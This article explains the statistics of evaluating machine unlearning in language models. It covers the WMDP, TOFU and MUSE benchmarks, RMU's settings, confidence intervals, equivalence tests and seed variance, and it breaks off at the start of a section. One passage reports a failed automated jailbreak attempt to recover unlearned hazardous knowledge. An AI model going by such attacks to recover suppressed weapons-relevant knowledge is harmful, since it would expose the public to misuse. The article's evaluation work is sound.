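# Hyperparameter tuning, checkpoint selection and statistical reporting in unlearning results

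## What an unlearning result reports and which choices lie behind it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. In a language model, that knowledge might be the details of a private person, the text of a copyrighted book, or facts that would help someone build a biological weapon. The surest way to remove it is to retrain the model from scratch on data that leaves it out. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, call this exact unlearning and judge it too expensive for practical use. Most research therefore concerns approximate methods, which briefly train the finished model further to move it towards the state that retraining would have produced.

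Unlearning papers usually report two scores. The first is accuracy on questions about the unwanted topic, which should fall, and the second is accuracy on questions about everything else, which should stay the same. Researchers make many decisions before they arrive at these scores, and readers cannot tell from the scores alone what those decisions were.

### The terms

The forget set is the data or knowledge that the model should lose, and the retain set is data that represents the knowledge it should keep. In principle, the retain set is the rest of the training data, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* that storage limits, privacy and lack of access often make that data unavailable. They instead use harmless text close to the forgotten topic, plus general text such as Wikipedia articles.

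A retain model is a reference model trained without the forget set. It gives unlearning a target, since a well-unlearned model should behave like the retain model, including its mistakes. Whether training one is practical depends on the kind of forgetting. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular documents, from unlearning in the fuller sense, which removes a whole area of knowledge. If researchers added the documents themselves in a brief final round of training, they can produce a retain model with little compute by repeating that round without those documents. But knowledge of virology, for example, is spread over an unknown part of the original training text, so a retain model for it would require a new training run from scratch.

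A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before an unlearning run, such as the learning rate or the weight on retention. A configuration is one full set of hyperparameter values. The model changes during the run, and a checkpoint is a copy saved at one point. A team that tries 20 configurations and saves five checkpoints from each therefore has 100 candidate models, of which it will normally publish one. In principle, the team chooses that model by its score on validation questions and computes the published score on separate test questions, but nothing stops it from using the same questions for both.

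### The benchmarks

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built a shared code library for unlearning research around WMDP, TOFU and MUSE, the three benchmarks they found to be the most cited and used.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. The benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (These add up to 3,668, but the paper's abstract gives a total of 4,157.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard, so the benchmark uses questions about precursors, neighbouring topics and single components as a proxy.

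Each question has four options, labelled A to D. The scoring program shows the model the question and takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The model therefore cannot decline to answer, and a model that knows nothing should score about 25%, the same as blind guessing, rather than zero. During unlearning, the model trains on a forget set of other text, not on the questions themselves. For biology, the forget set is a collection of research papers, including those the questions were drawn from. For cybersecurity, it is text from the code-hosting site GitHub.

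To measure retention, WMDP studies usually use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a general exam in the same four-option format. Its subjects include college biology, computer science, economics and law.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) poses an untraining problem in the sense above. The language model GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions with answers about each. Because the authors are fictional, a model can learn about them only from the extra round of training on these 4,000 pairs. The benchmark sets three tasks: forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which means 2, 10 or 20 authors and 40, 200 or 400 questions. Its forgetting score depends on a retain model, which takes little compute to train here. For every question in the forget set, *TOFU* computes a "truth ratio", the probability that a model gives to wrong answers divided by the probability that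 it gives to a reworded correct one. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retain model's. The p-value of that test is the forget quality. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the models, which counts as good forgetting.

MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books as its forget sets. It scores six properties: verbatim recall, factual recall, signs that the data was in the training set, retained ability, performance on larger forget sets, and performance under repeated unlearning requests.

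### RMU, step by step

Li and colleagues published the unlearning method Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) along with the WMDP questions. It has become a standard point of comparison, and it is simple enough to show where choices affect an unlearning result.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). RMU picks one layer and trains the model so that the activations on hazardous text turn into something useless while those on ordinary text stay put. The forget loss is

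$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot \mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set with $L_f$ tokens, $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation of the model in training at token $t$, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a vector of length one whose direction the program draws at random at the start and then leaves alone. The loss is small when every hazardous token produces the same meaningless vector $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$. The retain loss has the same shape, with a passage $x_r$ from the retain set (Wikipedia text) and with the original model's activations $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ as the target:

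$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$.

The scale $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and therefore how strongly the method distorts the activations. Length seems to matter more than direction. Li and colleagues first steered activations towards a chosen direction, then found that a random one worked as well if it was long enough. They attribute this to the later layers being unable to process activations of abnormal size.

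The retain weight $\alpha$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. A low $\alpha$ lets training increase forgetting even when this makes the model worse on ordinary text, while a very high $\alpha$ leaves the model almost unchanged.

RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, and the number of steps determines how far the unlearning goes. In plots for Yi-34B, a larger model, activations on hazardous text grew sharply only after about 200 steps, so 150 and 300 steps could well produce very different models.

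For the open model Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ after a search that also varied the number of steps (150, 300 and 500). For Yi-34B they used layer 15, $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$. No obvious rule relates the two sets of values, so in practice each new model needs its own search.

### The 2024 result and the choices behind it

With those settings, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25%, so RMU removed about five-sixths of the model's measured advantage over guessing on both topics. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. None of the three older methods in the same table came close. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, lowered accuracy there to 43.8% and lost seven points on MMLU.

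This is a real achievement, and the row became the reference for later work. It also depends on a series of decisions. The obvious one is the configuration, but the stopping point is another, because the row describes one model after a particular number of steps. Trying alternatives takes little time. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) timed an RMU run on Zephyr-7B at about a minute and a half, plus eight minutes for the evaluation, so a few dozen candidates fit into a working day.

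The result also depends on the unlearning seed, which sets the random numbers used in the run. RMU draws $\mathbf{u}$ at random, so a different seed gives a different model. The 2024 table has a single number in each cell and no measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell whether a second run would have given 31% or 35%.

The choice of questions matters most when measuring what the model retains. MMLU is an average over many subjects, most of them far from biological weapons or hacking. Li and colleagues report heavy losses in the two subjects closest to the forget set. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance, in virology and from 65.0% to 45.0% in computer security. Two later measurements also show losses outside the forget set. Ataee and Triantafillou applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity rose about ten-thousandfold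 on the forget set and about a hundredfold on related text that the model should have kept, but did not change on Wikipedia text. Ling and colleagues put a WMDP question in front of each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. The original Zephyr-7B got 55.9% right and the RMU version 29.5%. A one-point loss of general knowledge is therefore accurate for MMLU as usually given, but a poor guide to how the model handles harmless questions near the forgotten topic.

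The last choice is how much loss of retention the team will accept. A lower $\alpha$ or a longer run could have brought RMU's biology accuracy closer to 25%, but very likely with a larger drop in MMLU. The acceptable loss is a judgement about what the model is for, so two teams with the same method and data may reasonably set it differently.

### What newer results report

The 2024 row is now dated, but its test model is still in use. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) runs WMDP on Zephyr-7B with MMLU as the retention test, as do several other papers from the past few months. Some authors now repeat their runs, and RMU has been tested on newer models. The figures from Ling and colleagues are means over ten seeds. A second recent table, in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), starts from a base model with almost the same scores as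 Zephyr-7B but reports very different scores after unlearning.

| RMU result, accuracy in % | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Ling and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 28.6 | 44.0 → 26.6 | 58.1 → 56.5 |
| Ling and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 76.2 → 36.3 | 50.7 → 25.3 | 72.9 → 57.3 |
| *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* | 63.6 → 24.7 | 44.7 → 26.6 | 57.7 → 23.0 |

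On Zephyr-7B, the newer runs broadly confirm the old result, with slightly more forgetting and slightly less retention. RMU works less well on Qwen3-8B, a stronger model of similar size, where biology accuracy stays well above chance and MMLU drops by more than 15 points. The 2024 finding that RMU causes forgetting with little loss of general ability held for certain models and does not automatically extend to others.

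The model in the last row scores near chance on both the forgetting test and MMLU, so it has lost general knowledge along with the targeted knowledge. Judged by forgetting alone, its 24.7% would be the best result of the four. The value 22.95% appears three times in that paper's MMLU columns, for two different methods, which is what one would expect if the damaged models gave the same letter to every question. The paper reports running RMU according to its original protocol, so a method's name and a base model's starting scores evidently do not determine the result.

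Papers also differ in which of the two scores they hold fixed. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on StableLM Zephyr 3B, a smaller model, and picked a version of each with MMLU near 35%, down from 45% before unlearning. The paper's own method scored 36.5% on biology, down from 53.0%, and plain gradient ascent (training that makes the correct text less likely) scored 39.8%. The comparison between methods is fair, but all of them lowered MMLU by about ten points, ten times the drop with RMU in 2024.

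*SAUL* (2026) instead tunes all methods on Zephyr-7B until their average WMDP accuracy is close to 25%, then compares their MMLU scores. The paper's own method scores 54.2% ± 0.3 and the closest competing method 54.0% ± 0.4, a difference smaller than either margin.

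## Error from the number of test questions

An unlearning score varies by chance for at least two reasons. Repeating the unlearning run produces a slightly different model, and testing the same model on a different set of questions about the same topic produces a different score. The error from the questions is easier to estimate because it requires no extra training. When a paper leaves it out, readers can usually make a first estimate from the accuracy and the number of questions.

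### The standard error of an accuracy

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the authors could have written. The quantity of interest is the model's accuracy on the whole pool, $p$. On a single question the model scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the variance of that score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(0-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

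Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Because $p$ is unknown, researchers use the measured accuracy in its place in the formula. With many questions, the measured accuracy roughly follows a normal distribution around $p$ and falls within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ in about 95% of samples of questions. The 95% confidence interval is therefore the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If researchers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain $p$.

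After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.312 \times 0.688 / 1273} = 0.013$, or 1.3 points, and the margin is 2.5 points either way. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The last three rows assume a model that scores exactly 25%.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
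|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology after RMU | 1,273 | 31.2% | 1.3 | 28.7% to 33.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity after RMU | 1,987 | 28.2% | 1.0 | 26.2% to 30.2% |
| WMDP chemistry, model at chance | 408 | 25% | 2.1 | 20.8% to 29.2% |
| Any four-option test of 40 questions, model at chance | 40 | 25% | 6.8 | 11.6% to 38.4% |
| WMDP's "reconnaissance" category, model at chance | 20 | 25% | 9.7 | 6.0% to 44.0% |

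The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. WMDP as a whole has enough questions to keep the margin small, but its individual categories do not. Li and colleagues divide the cybersecurity questions into eight categories, and a claim based only on the 20 reconnaissance questions would be very weak.

Li and colleagues describe the two RMU scores as near random and give no interval. The intervals for both scores lie entirely above 25%, so the unlearned model still did better than guessing. On biology it got about 397 questions right, compared with the 318 expected from guessing. "Near random" is a fair description of how small the remaining advantage is, but it shouldn't be taken to mean that there was none.

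WMDP scores have sampling error even though every team uses the same 1,273 questions, because people cite them as evidence about hazardous knowledge in general, and the questions are only a sample of that knowledge. There would be no sampling error if the claim were only that a model scored 31.2% on this list. Experts wrote the questions to fit particular threats and did not draw them at random, so the formula probably understates how far the score could be from the model's overall level of hazardous knowledge.

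Part of the error comes from the scoring rule. WMDP scores only the most probable letter, which turns a probability into a 0 or a 1. Miller shows that on a two-option test where the probability of the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rounding triples the variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. He recommends using the probability of the correct option as the score wherever the format allows it. In unlearning, this score can't replace the usual accuracy, because it can miss knowledge that the model still has. If a model gives the right letter a probability of 26% on every question and each other letter slightly less, its average probability is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but its accuracy is 100%. A team could report both scores with no extra work.

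### Small sets and scores near zero

The normal interval is unreliable when there are few questions or the score is close to 0 or 1. If a model answers none of 40 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, even though the model's true accuracy could be above zero. Scores near 0 or 1 are common in unlearning, for example the share of forgotten answers that a model still reproduces, or the share of attacks that recover them.

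The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of $p$ instead of from the measured accuracy $\hat p$. It contains every $p$ for which the measured result lies within 1.96 standard errors. Solving that condition for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

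For 0 correct out of 40, the interval runs from 0 to 8.8%. For 10 out of 40, it runs from 14.2% to 40.2%, a little higher than the normal interval in the table.

Li and colleagues tested whether an automated search for jailbreaking text could recover knowledge from Yi-34B after RMU. They tried one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, and neither attack succeeded within 2,500 steps. They call the experiment qualitative, which is right, since with 0 successes in 2 attempts the Wilson interval for the success rate extends up to 66%.

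In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated models whose true accuracy they knew. They generated thousands of tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Normal intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation. Those meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests, and less often on smaller ones. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones contained the true accuracy about as often as intended at every test size.

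Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues and recommends the normal interval, but the practical difference is small on large tests. For RMU's biology score, the Wilson interval is 28.7% to 33.8%, a tenth of a point from the normal one. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal method works for large tests, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how large is large enough, and that the better interval takes one line of code. The choice hardly matters for WMDP as a whole, but there seems to be no good reason to use the normal interval for its small categories or for 40 questions from TOFU.

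### Questions that share an author or a paper

These formulas all assume that questions are independent. But TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and several of WMDP's biology questions may come from the same research paper. If unlearning removes a model's knowledge of one author but barely affects its knowledge of another, the 20 answers about each author will tend to be right or wrong together, so they contain less information than answers to 20 unrelated questions.

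Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists have used for a long time. For each question, subtract the average score of the whole test from the question's own score. Then add up these differences over all questions from source $c$ and call the total $T_c$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c T_c^2}$$

If the answers from a source are unrelated, their differences from the mean score largely cancel out when summed, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If all the answers from a source agree, the differences add up, and the source counts as a single observation. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

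A rougher formula for planning multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same source. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much this matters for language models. When 100 school mathematics problems came from 100 different templates, the score varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation was 0.74 for these templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository, so the correlation can't be guessed from the format.

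The correlation between questions about the same TOFU author or from the same WMDP paper would have to be measured. With an illustrative $\rho = 0.1$, TOFU's smallest task, which has 40 questions about two authors, would have a design effect of 2.9. The 40 questions would then be equivalent to about 14 independent ones, and the margin for an accuracy of 25% would grow from 13 points to 23. At the same $\rho$, if WMDP had five biology questions per paper, the margin for RMU would grow from 2.5 points to 3.0.

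The clustered standard error doesn't work with only two authors either, because two authors give almost no information about how much authors differ. One of Qiu's experiments had the same structure as TOFU's smallest task, with 40 programming tasks, 20 from each of two repositories. Intervals built by resampling whole repositories contained the true score 53% of the time instead of 95%. Estimating the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark and widening the ordinary interval accordingly raised this to about 95%. A team could do something similar with TOFU, which has 200 authors, by unlearning several other pairs of authors and measuring how much the results differ. This would take a few more short runs.

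Drawing several questions from the same paper matters most when the model has only partly forgotten the material. A model that is just guessing answers each question independently, even if they come from the same paper.

### Comparing two methods on the same questions

Most unlearning papers want to show that one method forgets more than another. Suppose method A leaves a model with 31% on the biology questions and method B leaves it with 28%. If all one has is the two scores, the variances add up:

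$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69 + 0.28 \times 0.72}{1273}} = 0.018$$

The difference is 3 points with a margin of error of 3.5, so the interval runs from −0.5 to 6.5. Because the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. A hard question is usually hard for both, and that shared difficulty drops out if one takes the difference question by question. Let $d$ be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. The difference on a single question is then 1, −1 or 0, and its standard error over the whole test is

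$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - (p_A - p_B)^2}{n}}$$

If the models differ in this way on 15% of the questions, the standard error is 1.1 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1, so the same two scores now show a real difference. Only A's model is right on about 115 of those questions and only B's on about 76, an imbalance that is hard to explain by luck.

Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it needs no new questions or runs. It does need the answers to individual questions, which a table of averages doesn't include. For example, in the comparison by Koh and colleagues, the published biology scores of their method (36.5%) and gradient ascent (39.8%) differ by 3.3 points, with a margin of error of 3.8. Both models started from the same original and may well agree on most questions. If they do, a paired analysis could show in a few minutes whether the scores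 really differ. Anyone with the answer files could run that analysis, which is a good reason to publish them.

Unfortunately, the gain disappears when unlearning succeeds. Two models that guess independently will disagree often. The share of questions that exactly one of them gets right is $d = p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$, and putting this into the paired formula gives

$$d - (p_A - p_B)^2 = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B),$$

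which is the unpaired variance again. At 31% and 28%, $d$ would be 42% and the standard error would be back at 1.8 points. Pairing helps to the extent that the models still know the same things, and a good unlearning method removes exactly that overlap.

The number of questions needed changes accordingly. Miller gives a formula for detecting a true difference $\delta$ in 80% of experiments with a 5% rate of false alarms:

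$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{V}{\delta^2}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single question. His example, with $V = 1/9$ and a difference of 3 points, requires 969 questions, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. Detecting the same difference between two unlearned models that differ on 15% of the questions takes about 1,300, roughly the size of WMDP's biology test. If the two models guess independently, both scoring close to 25%, it takes about 3,270. With the biology test's 1,273 questions, the smallest difference a team could reliably detect between two near-guessing models is close to 5 points. Many of the gaps that papers use to rank their methods at the low end of WMDP are smaller than this.

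### When a score near chance shows forgetting

A final accuracy that does not differ significantly from 25% does not show that unlearning succeeded, although this is a common argument. A significance test starts from the assumption that the model is guessing, and the result shows whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. If they aren't, the model may be guessing, or there may have been too few questions to detect that it isn't.

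On a 40-question test, a model must answer at least 16 questions correctly to score significantly above chance. A model that still knows enough to score 35% on the full pool of questions will fall short about seven times in ten. A team that treated falling short as proof of forgetting would therefore usually pass this model on 40 questions, but almost never on 1,273.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the model has not forgotten, and the team may claim forgetting only if the data contradict this. The team first states a margin, the largest distance from chance accuracy that it will count as forgetting. If chance is 25% and the margin is 5 points, the starting assumption is that the true accuracy lies outside the range from 20% to 30%. The team then calculates a 90% confidence interval (1.645 standard errors either way) and claims forgetting only if the whole interval lies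 inside that range. A 90% interval limits the chance of a false claim to 5%, because the true accuracy cannot be both below 20% and above 30%.

With a margin of 5 points around chance, RMU's cybersecurity score on Zephyr-7B just passes this test, with a 90% interval of 26.5% to 29.9%. Its biology score has an interval of 29.1% to 33.3%, so it fails, but it would pass with a margin of 10. Having fewer questions makes the test harder to pass, as it should. A model that scored exactly 25% on the 408 chemistry questions would pass with a margin of 5. With the same score on 40 questions, it would fail even with a margin of 10, because the interval would run from 14% to 36%. A score of exactly 25% can pass with a margin of 5 only if there are more than 200 questions.

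The lower limit matters too, because a model that doesn't know the answers should score close to chance. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so random guessing should score 25%, with a margin of 0.7 percentage points. The damaged models described earlier scored 22.95%, which is too low to be explained by guessing.

The same reasoning applies to retention. Without the individual answers, the margin of error on RMU's one-point loss in MMLU is about 1.2 points. Calling the drop statistically insignificant would be correct but misleading, because the data are as compatible with a loss of 2 points as with no loss. A claim that a method preserves general ability needs a stated limit on the acceptable loss and a confidence interval that stays within it.

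Choosing an acceptable margin above chance is difficult, and statistical methods can't determine it. Ten points above chance may be harmless for trivia but unacceptable for virology. A team that calls 31% "near random" has already chosen a margin without saying so. Stating the margin in advance would at least let others disagree with it.

### TOFU's forget quality

TOFU's forget quality builds the reversed logic into the score itself, since a high p-value counts as good forgetting. The p-value comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value $x$, let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's truth ratios that are at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retain model. The test looks for the largest gap between the two curves:

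$$D = \max_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|$$

A gap of 0 means that the two sets of ratios have the same distribution, and a gap of 1 means that they don't overlap. As *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) sets out, the test then multiplies the gap by a factor that grows with the sample size and converts the result into a p-value through an infinite series. Both models answer the same $n$ questions, and in that case the first term of the series is nearly the whole of it. This gives the approximation in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026):

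$$p \approx 2\,e^{-nD^2}$$

The exponent contains both the number of questions and the gap, so the p-value falls sharply if the forget set grows while the gap stays the same. The table shows this effect for TOFU's three tasks. Its last column gives the average gap expected by chance alone between two independent samples from the same distribution.

| Task | Questions | Forget quality for a gap of 0.2 | Largest gap with p above 0.05 | Average gap from luck alone |
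|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Forget 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Forget 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

An unlearned model whose truth ratios are 0.2 away from the retain model's thus gets a forget quality of 0.40 on the smallest task and a very low one on the largest, even though it is equally close to the retain model in both cases. With 40 questions, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.2, so the test correctly finds no evidence of a difference, but it is a mistake to treat that result as evidence of forgetting.

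*DP2Unlearning* (2025) treats any p-value of 0.05 or more as a sign of good forgetting and defends the threshold by citing the dataset's 4,000 question-answer pairs. But forget quality uses only the questions in the forget set, which has at most 400.

A p-value is also a poor scale for ranking successful methods. If an unlearned model matched the retain model perfectly and the two samples were independent, its p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a method with 0.9 would be no better than one with 0.3. In TOFU the samples are not independent, because both models answer the same questions, and a question with an unusual truth ratio for one model will often have an unusual one for the other. This tends to make the gap between the two samples smaller, and the p-value higher, than if they were independent. Maini and colleagues compared retain models trained on slightly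 different data, and all six p-values were above 0.76. They present this as a check that the score works, and it does show that similar models get high values, but it also suggests that the test is more lenient than its nominal 5% threshold implies.

Maini and colleagues had good reasons for designing forget quality this way. They rejected tests that compare only averages or medians, since two models can have the same average and still behave differently. They rejected raw probabilities because these can differ between two retain models trained with different random seeds. A more direct approach, used in a 2023 competition on unlearning, compares hundreds of unlearned models with hundreds of retrained ones, but this takes too much computing for large language models. Forget quality needs only one retain model and a few minutes of computing.

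Within one task the number of questions is fixed, so a smaller gap always means a higher p-value, and methods keep the same order whichever of the two a paper reports. The objection about sample size applies when someone compares scores between tasks or treats 0.05 as a pass mark. Even then, a small forget set does not guarantee a good score. In the original experiments, none of the four basic methods scored above 0.05 on the 1% task, even after twice the usual amount of training. On Llama-2-7B the score never exceeded 0.01, which means that the gaps were at least 0.36, large enough to detect with 40 questions. The small set makes failure harder to detect in methods that fail less badly, and these are the ones that later papers compare.

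Maini and colleagues point out that a model that produces gibberish may match the retain model's truth ratios by giving right and wrong answers equally low probabilities. They rely on the separate retention score to detect such models.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found a case that the retention score would not catch. They applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B on the 1% task and reported forget quality as a logarithm, as many papers do. The logarithm rose from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still repeated word for word the answers it was meant to forget. The method had lowered the probability of the reworded answers, which the truth ratio uses, while barely changing that of the originals. A value of −5.03 is still far below any pass mark, but the large rise in p-value corresponded to no forgetting that a user would notice.

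Three of TOFU's five authors also worked on OpenUnlearning, which gives forget quality a smaller role. Dorna and colleagues keep it in the library as a privacy metric and note that such metrics often depend on a retain model, which real applications lack. They tested how well 12 metrics distinguished models trained on the forget set from models that weren't, and included a version of the truth ratio but not the p-value built on it. The truth ratio scored highest, at 0.95 out of 1. This suggests that the truth ratio itself is sound and that the weakness is in converting it into a p-value.

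### Reporting the gap with an interval

The simplest fix is to report the gap $D$ itself, which means the same thing for 40 questions as for 400, with an interval that reflects the sample size. The critical values of the test give a rough 95% margin of 0.30 for 40 questions and 0.10 for 400. A measured gap of 0.2 would appear as "0 to 0.5" on the smallest task and "0.1 to 0.3" on the largest. Readers would see that the first result is barely informative and that the second shows a moderate difference. The measured gap is never negative and chance inflates it, so papers should also report the gap between two retain models for comparison.

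A team could also run an equivalence test, stating in advance that it will accept a true gap of up to 0.2. With 400 questions, it can claim success if the measured gap is at most 0.1, but with 40 it can't claim success at all, because even a measured gap of zero is consistent with a true gap of 0.3. Demonstrating forgetting on TOFU's smallest task therefore requires more questions about the same two authors, and ideally more authors. A language model wrote TOFU's questions, so producing more would take little effort.

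Cho and colleagues propose a different distance, FADE. It samples 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model and from the retain model, and measures how much less probable each model's answers are under the other model. Because FADE compares the answers the models produce, it doesn't depend on one chosen wording. Extra questions make it more precise without pushing it up or down. Their plots include the FADE value that training randomness alone produces, which serves as a natural zero point. By this measure, many methods left the model further from the retain model than it was before unlearning. FADE requires all this sampling and, like forget quality, a retain model.

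The plots show a spread too, but it is the standard deviation over three random seeds and doesn't include the error from the questions. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025), the most careful treatment of intervals in the recent unlearning literature, also leaves this error out. It calculates how many runs a team needs for a 95% interval of a chosen width and recommends Wilson intervals for accuracies near 0 or 1, but its interval describes how much the score would change with new runs on the same questions. Averaging over runs removes the part of the question error that comes from lucky and unlucky guesses. The part that comes from which facts the questions happen to ask about remains, and the spread between runs doesn't include it.

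## Variation between random seeds

An unlearning score also changes when researchers repeat the run with a different seed. Researchers who report a spread over seeds have usually changed only some of the seeds involved, and the meaning of the spread depends on which ones they changed.

### Where the randomness enters

The training seed controls the random choices made in training the original model, such as its initial weights and the order of its training data. The unlearning seed controls the order of the forget and retain data during unlearning, and any values the method draws at random, such as RMU's target vector. Scores can also vary on some benchmarks that grade written answers, because language models often pick each word at random according to its probability, so the same unlearned model can score differently on two attempts. WMDP avoids this because its scoring program takes the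 most probable answer letter.

Published spreads often mix these sources. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) ran unlearning three times on TOFU and used a different seed to generate the answers for each run. On one model, the word overlap between the answers and the forgotten text was 0.027 ± 0.005, a margin that includes variation from both unlearning and sampling. Generating several sets of answers from one unlearned model would separate the two without more unlearning runs.

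Papers also use different terms for seeds. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, compare methods over three "training seeds". These are unlearning seeds in this report's terms, because all the runs start from the same finished model and only the unlearning changes.

Even a fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical results, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run. When Seo and Kim ran the same unmodified model on two devices, its answers differed on 20 of 2,358 questions. Training can amplify small differences like these.

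### Why deterministic methods vary too

Some unlearning methods use no random numbers. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), a method for image classifiers, measures how important each weight is for the forget set and for the retain set. It shrinks a weight if the ratio of forget-set to retain-set importance exceeds a threshold. Separate runs on the same original model make identical changes, so researchers have usually run SSD only once.

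SSD's result still depends on the model it starts from. Two classifiers trained on the same images with different seeds may be equally accurate but store what they have learned in different weights, so a weight just above SSD's threshold in one can be just below it in the other. SSD's output therefore varies with the training seed, even though SSD itself is deterministic. Repeating the run with new unlearning seeds can't reveal this variation, because every repetition from the same model produces the same result.

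Lanyon and colleagues found that results from the published SSD code varied between unlearning seeds because of a mistake in the code. SSD is meant to square each image's gradient and then average the squares, but the code averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring, so the result depended on which images shared a batch. After they corrected this, results still varied between training seeds but no longer between unlearning seeds.

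Unlearning results for language models also vary with the random seed. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports unlearning experiments on the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B with four seeds. The 95% intervals for the probability the model gave to the text it was meant to forget were narrow for the first few steps, then widened steadily as small initial differences grew. This suggests that a long run needs more seeds than a short one.

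### Splitting the variance

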